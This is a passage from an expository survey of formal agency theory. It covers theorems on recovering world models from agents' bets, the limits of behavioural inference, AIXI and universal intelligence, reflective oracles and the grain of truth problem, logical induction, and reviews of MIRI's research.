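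This is partly because Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true state of the world, not what the agent observes. If every state looks the same and goals refer only to observations, a blind agent can be optimal without knowing any probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the result fail, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

Nayebi's approach to partial observation seems more natural, because the agent bets on what it will observe. A test specifies a series of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent bets on whether the actions will produce one of them. The simplest form of these bets is not enough to recover the probabilities. Suppose a coin under a cup shows heads with probability 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in another. An optimal agent bets on heads in both, so its bets don't distinguish the two worlds. Looking repeatedly does not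 help, because it is the same coin every time. In the drawer example, each pull was a fresh trial, so we could turn one probability into a series of different bets.

Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on heads and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent will prefer the lottery once the chance of winning it exceeds the probability of heads. This is similar to Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem, where a bookmaker could charge the gambler any price between 0 and 1. If we use K evenly spaced lotteries, we can estimate the probability of heads from the agent's choices with an average squared error of at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average regret. For an optimal agent and ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05.

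The same reasoning gives a theorem about memory. Suppose two junctions in a building look the same to a robot, but the exit is straight ahead with probability 0.9 at one and 0.1 at the other. If the robot has forgotten which way it came, it must place the same bet at both, so it wins half of its bets on average when it could have won 90%, and its regret is 0.44. An agent with low enough regret must therefore remember whatever distinguishes situations that look alike but call for opposite, confident bets.

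Nayebi derives several further results from this. If the right bet depends on which of several regimes applies, such as a busy or a quiet period for a delivery robot, the agent has to keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares such persistent internal variables to emotions, which also affect many kinds of behaviour at once. The comparison is looser than the theorem, since a calendar would also count as keeping track of the regime. Another result is that two agents with low regret on the same tests must have equivalent memories, apart from how they label them. But this depends heavily on the assumption that neither agent remembers anything the tests do not require, which rules out every superfluous difference between them.

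### What behaviour cannot reveal

The first limit concerns agents that pursue only one-step goals, such as getting the drawer open with the next action. We can infer from their choices which action is more likely to work. But if the robot prefers pulling to pushing, pulling might work 90% of the time and pushing 80%, or pulling 20% and pushing 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't bound any single probability from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one. They argue that any choice is optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and the probability there could be anything.

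They conclude that world models are necessary only for agents that pursue goals with several steps. This seems to depend on which goals we allow. Long goals matter in the theorem because repeated pulls provide something to compare the drawer's probability with. Nayebi's lotteries provide this directly, so a robot choosing between a lottery and a bet on a single pull would reveal the probability through its choices.

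Another limit concerns counterfactuals, which even a perfect experiment can leave open. Suppose that a door opens half of the time when an agent pushes it and half of the time when it pulls, and that a hidden latch resets at random after every attempt. We can imagine two mechanisms:

- The latch is either loose or stuck. If it is loose, both pushing and pulling open the door, and if it is stuck, neither does.
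- The latch has two positions. In one of them only pushing opens the door, and in the other only pulling does.

Both mechanisms give the same transition probabilities, so the same policies are optimal for every goal. But if an agent pushes and the door stays shut, pulling would have failed under the first mechanism and worked under the second. Nayebi concludes that no amount of competence at these goals will determine whether pulling would have worked, unless each action has a certain outcome and nothing hidden remains to ask about.

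Transition probabilities can also leave open what causes what within a single state. Suppose the state of a room includes both its temperature and the reading on a thermometer. An agent can achieve any goal about the two if it knows how likely each combination is to follow from each action. It does not need to know that the temperature causes the reading rather than the reverse. If somebody breaks the thermometer, though, this agent may no longer know what to do. Richens and colleagues infer from this that adapting to new environments, as in the 2024 theorem, requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. They suggest that abilities may form a hierarchy, much like Pearl's three levels, in which each ability requires a different amount of causal knowledge.

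An agent's behaviour also need not determine every transition in its environment. Lu and colleagues show that, outside the transitions on which an agent has passed their tests, any complete model built from its behaviour must differ noticeably from the real environment. So an auditor who knows that an agent is competent at logging in to a website and checking out cannot work out the rest of the site from the agent's choices.

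All of this assumes that we can set the agent many different goals. An agent with a single fixed goal reveals far less about its environment. Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair have analysed this case using information theory, for agents that maximize a reward. A symmetry argument gives an idea of the amounts involved. Suppose an environment has 20 states and 5 actions, and we initially have no reason to think any action is more useful than another in any state. Each of the 5²⁰ possible policies is then equally likely to be optimal, so learning which one is optimal gives us 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. That is a tiny part of what there is to know about the environment, which has 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

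### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They recovered the probabilities with a simplified method that compares a run of successes with a run of failures, similar to the one Cifuentes later analysed.

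The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for three amounts of training. The depth is roughly the number of steps in the goals.

| Depth of goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

An agent's experience affected the error much more than the depth of its goals did. Beyond a depth of about 50, longer goals hardly reduced the error, presumably because the remaining error came from the agent's ignorance of the environment. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of these agents. The method still worked, and the average error fell as depth increased and average regret decreased, roughly as the theorem predicts for the worst case.

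But these agents had models from the start. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to choose its bets. The experiment shows that one can read an agent's model from its choices when the agent has one and uses it. It does not test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without any explicit model would contain one. Testing that claim would require agents that had learned to pursue such goals by trial and error. Richens and colleagues suggest trying the method on agents that other researchers have recently built to accept goals in this formal language.

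### Whether the model is inside the agent

The theorems about recovery concern an agent's policy, that is, which action it takes for each goal and history, and not how the agent produces that policy. An agent could consist of nothing but a huge printed table with the correct first move for every bet. The table would contain the drawer's probability only in the sense that anyone could work it out from the entries. Richens and colleagues accept this. They say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

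Even so, the result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, which a regulator that always closes the shutters can satisfy. An agent that always makes the same bet would have a failure rate close to 1 on some of the goals. The recovery method is also the same for every agent and environment, and its only input is the policy, so the probabilities must come from the policy. This is an advantage over using a second network to read a model from a neural network's internal activity, as Arghal and colleagues did, because it can be unclear which of the two networks contained the information.

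The theorems do constrain what is inside the agent in one respect. The robot has to place its bet with its first step, so the information must already be in the agent, in some form, before it touches the drawer. This requirement also limits what the theorems show about Brooks's view. A robot that was allowed to practise could pull the drawer a hundred times, count the openings, and then place an excellent bet, using the world as its own model. The goals rule this out by requiring the bet first. Richens and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing out that some tasks allow no second attempt, for instance because failure would be fatal, but Brooks's robots were mostly doing things they could try again.

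Nayebi's theorem about memory puts a stronger constraint on the agent's internal states. If two histories call for opposite, confident bets, an agent with low enough regret cannot be in the same internal state after both, whatever it is made of. The theorem leaves open how the agent represents the difference.

Richens and colleagues also recover the true probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs, which are needed to find where the agent is mistaken. To recover the beliefs, they offer a variant that assumes the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model. The same bets then reveal that model, whether or not it is accurate. This assumption is weaker than those decision theorists usually make to infer beliefs from choices, since it allows the agent to plan imperfectly and does not require it to rank all its options. But it assumes that the agent has a model, which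 was the thing to be proved.

### Use on real systems

Richens and colleagues hope the method will help with safety. Several safety proposals rely on an accurate model of the environment to check an AI system's plans before it carries them out. People may not be able to build such a model for every environment in which capable systems will operate. If every sufficiently capable system contains one, people could extract it, and the model would improve as the system did.

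Their paper's only demonstration uses the environment with 20 states. Cifuentes and Nayebi report no experiments, though Nayebi suggests that the lottery bets might suit the most advanced agents in open-ended settings. None of the three papers recovers a model from a system that people use.

This is difficult to apply because somebody has to write down the states, and the agent has to be able to return to them. A chatbot whose state includes everything it has written so far can never return to an earlier state, so it cannot try the same thing ten times. The lottery bets avoid this problem because they can apply to a single occasion, but they also test arithmetic. A language model might know that a command fails 30% of the time and still misjudge whether it will fail more than 28 times in 100, and it would then be judged to have a poor model of the command. If a system understands questions,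 it may be simpler to ask it for the probability, although bets have the advantage that the agent loses something if it answers carelessly.

### The four questions

The theorems answer an important part of the older question of whether intelligent behaviour requires a model of the world. Any agent that can commit in advance to correct answers to enough questions about what its actions will lead to must contain the information needed to predict their results. Put this way, the conclusion sounds much less surprising than "general agents contain world models". The theorems also show that this information can be recovered from the agent's choices alone, that the agent need not be close to optimal, and how accurate the information must be. They leave open whether agents that can explore before they commit, as most animals and many robots can, need a model.

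These proofs are among the best results on limits and exact conditions that any formal concept of agency has produced. They cover every agent that meets the performance condition, whatever its design or training, and give explicit bounds. The negative results are just as useful, because they show which facts about the environment cannot be inferred from an agent's competence. However, meeting the performance condition is sufficient but not necessary for having a world model, since an agent with an accurate model can still perform badly if it plans badly.

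The theorems also come with a complete procedure, which few other results about agency do. A program can run it on a policy to get a table of probabilities, without anyone having to judge what the agent wants. The procedure needs a finite list of states and an agent that accepts goals of the right form. It works partly because the definition of an agent requires only a measurable level of performance. The definition does not settle whether a thermostat has goals, but the theorems do not apply to a thermostat, which does not accept goals.

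Other fields have had little time to take up the results. So far the theorems have mostly borrowed from other fields, using an old technique from statistics and economics that reveals a probability by offering a choice between a bet and a lottery. The theorems are most likely to be useful in neuroscience. Nayebi points out that artificial networks trained on more general tasks tend to develop internal activity more like that of animal brains, and suggests that this is because both must make the same distinctions to do the same tasks. Biologists could test this by comparing animals and networks on tasks that require them to remember different things.

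## Theories of ideal reasoners

Researchers can also define the best conceivable agent and study what it would do. These definitions usually ignore the time and computing power that thinking takes. The agent can weigh every hypothesis that a computer could express and plan as far ahead as it likes, so it needs none of the shortcuts that make real agents hard to describe. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the best-known example, AIXI, in 2000.

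### AIXI and the measure of intelligence

AIXI interacts with an environment that receives its actions and returns observations and rewards. It does not know which environment it is in, and assumes only that a program could calculate the environment's probabilities. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It gives every such environment a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight.
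2. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes's rule, so environments that made the observation likely gain weight at the expense of the others.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward over all the environments, allowing for the fact that it will choose in the same way later.

Favouring short programs is a version of Occam's razor. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but it takes more bits to write down than 2k. Shane Legg and Hutter used this example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines the intelligence of an agent π as

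Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is capped at 1. An agent therefore scores well if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count the most.

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it does well only at chess, an environment with a small weight, and fails in much simpler ones. An agent that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds scores higher still, since it can learn, for example, to alternate between two actions. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximizes the same sum. But no program can calculate K or the exact score, or act exactly as AIXI would.

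### The choice of reference machine

K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language or, in Turing's terms, on the universal machine that runs the program. This ordinarily matters little, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that translation program to K. The choice of machine is also fairly harmless in the method of pure prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which AIXI extends. If a program of K bits generates a sequence, Solomonoff's method makes at most about K mistakes in predicting it, so a new machine adds only a fixed number of mistakes.

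Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such protection. Their main construction deters the agent from experimenting. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", there is an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has a program short enough that AIXI initially treats it as ten times as likely as the usual mixture. Both predict the same observations while the agent obeys, so the odds stay at ten to one. If the value of any course of action lies between 0 and 1, breaking the rule is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so AIXI will obey for as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying.

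In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the rule could get only every third bit right. AIXI would follow it and do worse than someone flipping a coin.

The intelligence measure has the same weakness, because an agent's score depends on the choice of machine. If AIXI, defined on one machine, starts by going left, a second machine can give 99% of the weight to an environment where going left first means no reward ever and any other first move means full reward forever. On the second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that the machine can be chosen so that any given computable policy, even doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as we like.

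We could not exclude such machines as unnatural by requiring that short programs can translate between them and some standard machine. The machine that enforces "do nothing" at odds of ten to one needs only about four extra bits to imitate the standard one. Translation in the other direction has to describe the rule, but that description is also short. The choice of standard machine would also still be arbitrary. Markus Müller had earlier tried to single out the natural machines mathematically, without success.

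Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy has this property, so it is no reason to prefer AIXI. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that leads to a situation where the two first act differently, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as the policy does and none to an agent that acts as the rival does. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

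AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never try any others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration can fix this. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent repeatedly picks an environment at random, with probability proportional to that environment's current weight, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. On average, such an agent eventually does about as well as one that knows the true environment. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can also meet standards of this kind by falling into a trap, where even the best policy gets little reward.

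Turing's definition of computation does not depend on the choice of universal machine, because all universal machines can compute the same functions. But AIXI's behaviour can depend entirely on that choice, so Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

### Players who reason about each other

AIXI considers only environments that a program could compute, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains a second AIXI. Game theorists had already encountered a version of this problem.

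In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that people who play the same game repeatedly will eventually come very close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. They assumed that each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs, and that those beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using (the "grain of truth"). The result is attractive because it explains why players would reach an equilibrium without assuming that they start in one.

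But it was unclear whether players could meet the condition. My best strategy depends on what I think you might do, which depends on what you think I might do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains every best response to beliefs about which of those strategies the other players will use.

It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose the game is repeated, and the only strategies are to cooperate until a certain round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then always defect. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, the best response is also of this kind. If we add tit for tat, which copies the other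 player's last move, some best responses fall outside the class.

Larger classes of strategies looked hopeless. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If both players learned to predict each other perfectly, both would win every round, which is impossible. John Nachbar and others used difficulties like this to prove that no class of strategies can meet several reasonable-looking conditions at once.

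### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Will this program print 1 with a probability above p?", where the program may flip coins and consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. It also has some freedom when the program might never print anything.

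Because the oracle can answer at random, it avoids the contradiction in the halting argument. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, whichever answer it gave. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and either answer is allowed.

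Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proved in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that an oracle can do this for all programs at once. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed how to approximate one in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their procedure fixes rough answers to the first few questions and checks them by running the programs for a limited number of steps. It then adds more questions, precision and time, and revises earlier answers when it gets stuck. It revises each answer only finitely often, so the answers converge, but we never know how close they are to their limits. A reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem, because its answers can be random and so don't always reveal whether a program halts.

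Leike and colleagues took as their class everything that a program with access to one reflective oracle can do. This class solves the grain of truth problem for the following reasons:

1. It contains every computable strategy.
2. An average over the whole class, weighted by a player's beliefs, also belongs to the class. Some programs in the average may run forever without choosing a move, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities consistently.
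3. A player who knows the values of two actions, each between 0 and 1, can write a program that prints 1 with probability (1 + the first value − the second value)/2. The oracle can say whether this is above one half, and so which action is better. For example, values of 0.7 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.6.

Without the oracle, a program comparing two equal values could calculate digits forever. The oracle always answers, and either answer is right when the values are equal. A best response to any beliefs about the class is therefore in the class too. Ties also explain how players who always choose a best action can play matching pennies at random. In equilibrium, heads and tails have the same value, so the oracle's coin flips settle the choice. Nachbar's impossibility proof does not apply to the class because it contains random strategies that no deterministic strategy in the class can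 imitate, and one of his conditions rules this out.

Players who have to learn the rules of the game as well as each other's strategies can still fail to reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player might repeat heads, heads, tails while the other always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three, and the second could easily do better. But if both have the kind of beliefs that keep AIXI doing nothing, neither will ever change strategy. Leike and colleagues proved that players who use Thompson sampling approach an equilibrium in any computable game.

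They also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers their players when the game is known, but did not prove that its conditions hold. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) proved that they do in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They constructed the class of strategies and the players' beliefs explicitly, and showed that the players need not know that the others reason as they do. They also applied the method to an agent that predicts its own future choices instead of planning them. Earlier work on such agents had assumed that the agent's policy belongs to the class it reasons about, but gave no example of this. Wyeth and colleagues gave an example.

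All the players must consult the same oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. So the theorem shows that Kalai and Lehrer's condition can hold for a rich class of strategies, but gives little reason to think it holds for any actual players.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

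The players in these theorems have unlimited time to think. Someone who wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 could work it out but may not have the time, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires us to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be certain of the digit too.

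Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, used an imaginary market to propose a standard for reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A theorem prover slowly publishes theorems. Traders are reasonably fast programs that decide each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not, considering every combination of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit.

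The standard is similar to the coherence arguments about bets that guarantee a loss, except that it protects the reasoner only against fast traders. This makes it achievable. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) puts the main theorem, some program meets the standard for any theorem prover. The program works roughly like this:

1. List all the traders, limit how much each can lose, and combine them into one fund in which traders further down the list count for less.
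2. On day n, search for prices at which the fund's trades that day gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The fund gains at most a dollar over all days combined. No trader can gain without limit, because the fund would then do so too. Suitable prices always exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. Without that rule, no price would work for the statement "this statement's price today is below 50 cents", since traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise.

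Many properties follow from the standard, and the proofs usually describe a trader who would profit if the property failed. For example, prices must settle down, because if the price of a share kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could earn 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. A logical inductor also learns to give high probabilities to theorems that follow a recognizable pattern before anyone has proved them. If no fast method can predict the distant digits of π, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the nth digit being a 7. It never becomes completely certain of a statement that the theorem prover can neither prove nor refute. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this last requirement to Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability*, the book in which he described explication.

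They admit that the method has "abysmal runtime", since it considers every possible trader and searches for prices by trial and error. Even a better program could not tell us in advance, for every provable statement, how long its price may take to approach a dollar. Suppose we could calculate, for any statement and any level below a dollar, a day by which the price would have risen above that level if the statement were provable. We could then determine whether any statement is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a level that the price had failed to reach by its deadline. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement stays below some level short of a dollar. But no program can determine provability for all statements, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem.

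A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, takes no actions, and does not choose which statements to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it is not a method for making decisions. They could not prove that it gives reasonable answers when an agent that knows its own program considers what would happen if it took an action that its program logically rules out. Logical induction is therefore a theory of probability for reasoners with limited time, and an agent could use it as a component.

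### What reviewers thought

MIRI employed most of the researchers who developed reflective oracles and logical induction. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review several of MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its research agenda had little potential to reduce those risks compared with others the foundation might support. The foundation still gave MIRI $500,000, although its impression was that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might have produced the reviewed work in one to three years.

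In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years. It remained sceptical of the research on the whole, but after a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation, it saw a much stronger case that MIRI's work might prove extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy was judging whether the work would make AI safer, which is a narrower question than whether the concepts are fruitful, but its change of mind suggests that logical induction impressed people who had not been impressed before.

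### Whether unlimited agents are a different subject

Ngo objected to theories of ideal reasoners in a discussion with Turner about the power-seeking theorems. He argued that AIXI is "brute force search, which is a totally different thing" from intelligence, and that the two look alike only when resources are infinite. Likewise, he considered a table of the best move in every situation a cheat sheet, not a skill. Turner answered that physicists who want to know how a cow rolls downhill do well to start with a spherical cow and correct the model later. Ngo replied that some simplifications are too extreme to correct, such as treating the cow as infinitely heavy. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring the point had been a serious error.

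Computer scientists use Turing machines to study laptops, even though a Turing machine can use as much tape and time as it needs. Like a laptop, a Turing machine works in small steps, and any calculation it finishes uses a finite amount of tape. But no machine could carry out AIXI's method, however much tape and time it had.

Turing's best-known results are limits, and a limit on unlimited machines also applies to limited ones. If no program can solve the halting problem with unlimited time, no laptop can solve it either. But a proof that an unlimited agent would do well does not show that a limited agent would. Negative results about ideal reasoners may therefore be more useful than positive ones. For example, Leike and Hutter point out that beliefs like those that keep AIXI doing nothing can trap any agent that acts on an average over possible environments, if its starting weights are bad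 enough.

Positive results about unlimited systems can still guide practice. Shannon's proof used codes that no receiver could decode in practice, and engineers approached his limit 45 years later. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will be useful in a similar way, and note that Solomonoff's uncomputable method shares its basic idea with practical methods that combine the predictions of many models. But Shannon's theorem gave engineers a number to aim for, and logical induction does not, because nobody can calculate how quickly its prices should converge.

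### How much the ideals have achieved

The solution to the grain of truth problem is one of the few cases where work on formal agents settled a question first asked in another field. The problem dates from 1993, and solving it took 23 years, or 32 if we count to the complete proof for known games. Part of the credit belongs to the theory of computation, because the new ingredient was a kind of oracle. The players are the expected utility maximizers that economists had used for decades. Legg and Hutter's measure did not settle what intelligence is, since it can rank the same two agents in opposite orders depending on the choice of reference machine.

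The limits proved in this area are modest. Leike and Hutter's results apply to every computable policy, and the bound on logical inductors applies to every possible inductor, but both mostly show that an ideal lacks a property its designers would have liked. Neither gives an exact condition that separates good reasoners from bad ones, the way Shannon's capacity separates possible communication rates from impossible ones.

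These theories do worst at providing procedures. A logical inductor is a program, but nobody could run it for long enough to learn anything. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimated the intelligence score by testing agents on randomly generated programs, which avoids calculating the Kolmogorov complexity K. The tester must still choose a language for those programs, which means choosing a reference machine.

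Researchers outside AI have taken some notice of this work. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which draws on research into decisions with missing data, welcomes Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by performance in a wide range of environments. But it rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, and therefore the weights that combine performance across environments into a single number.
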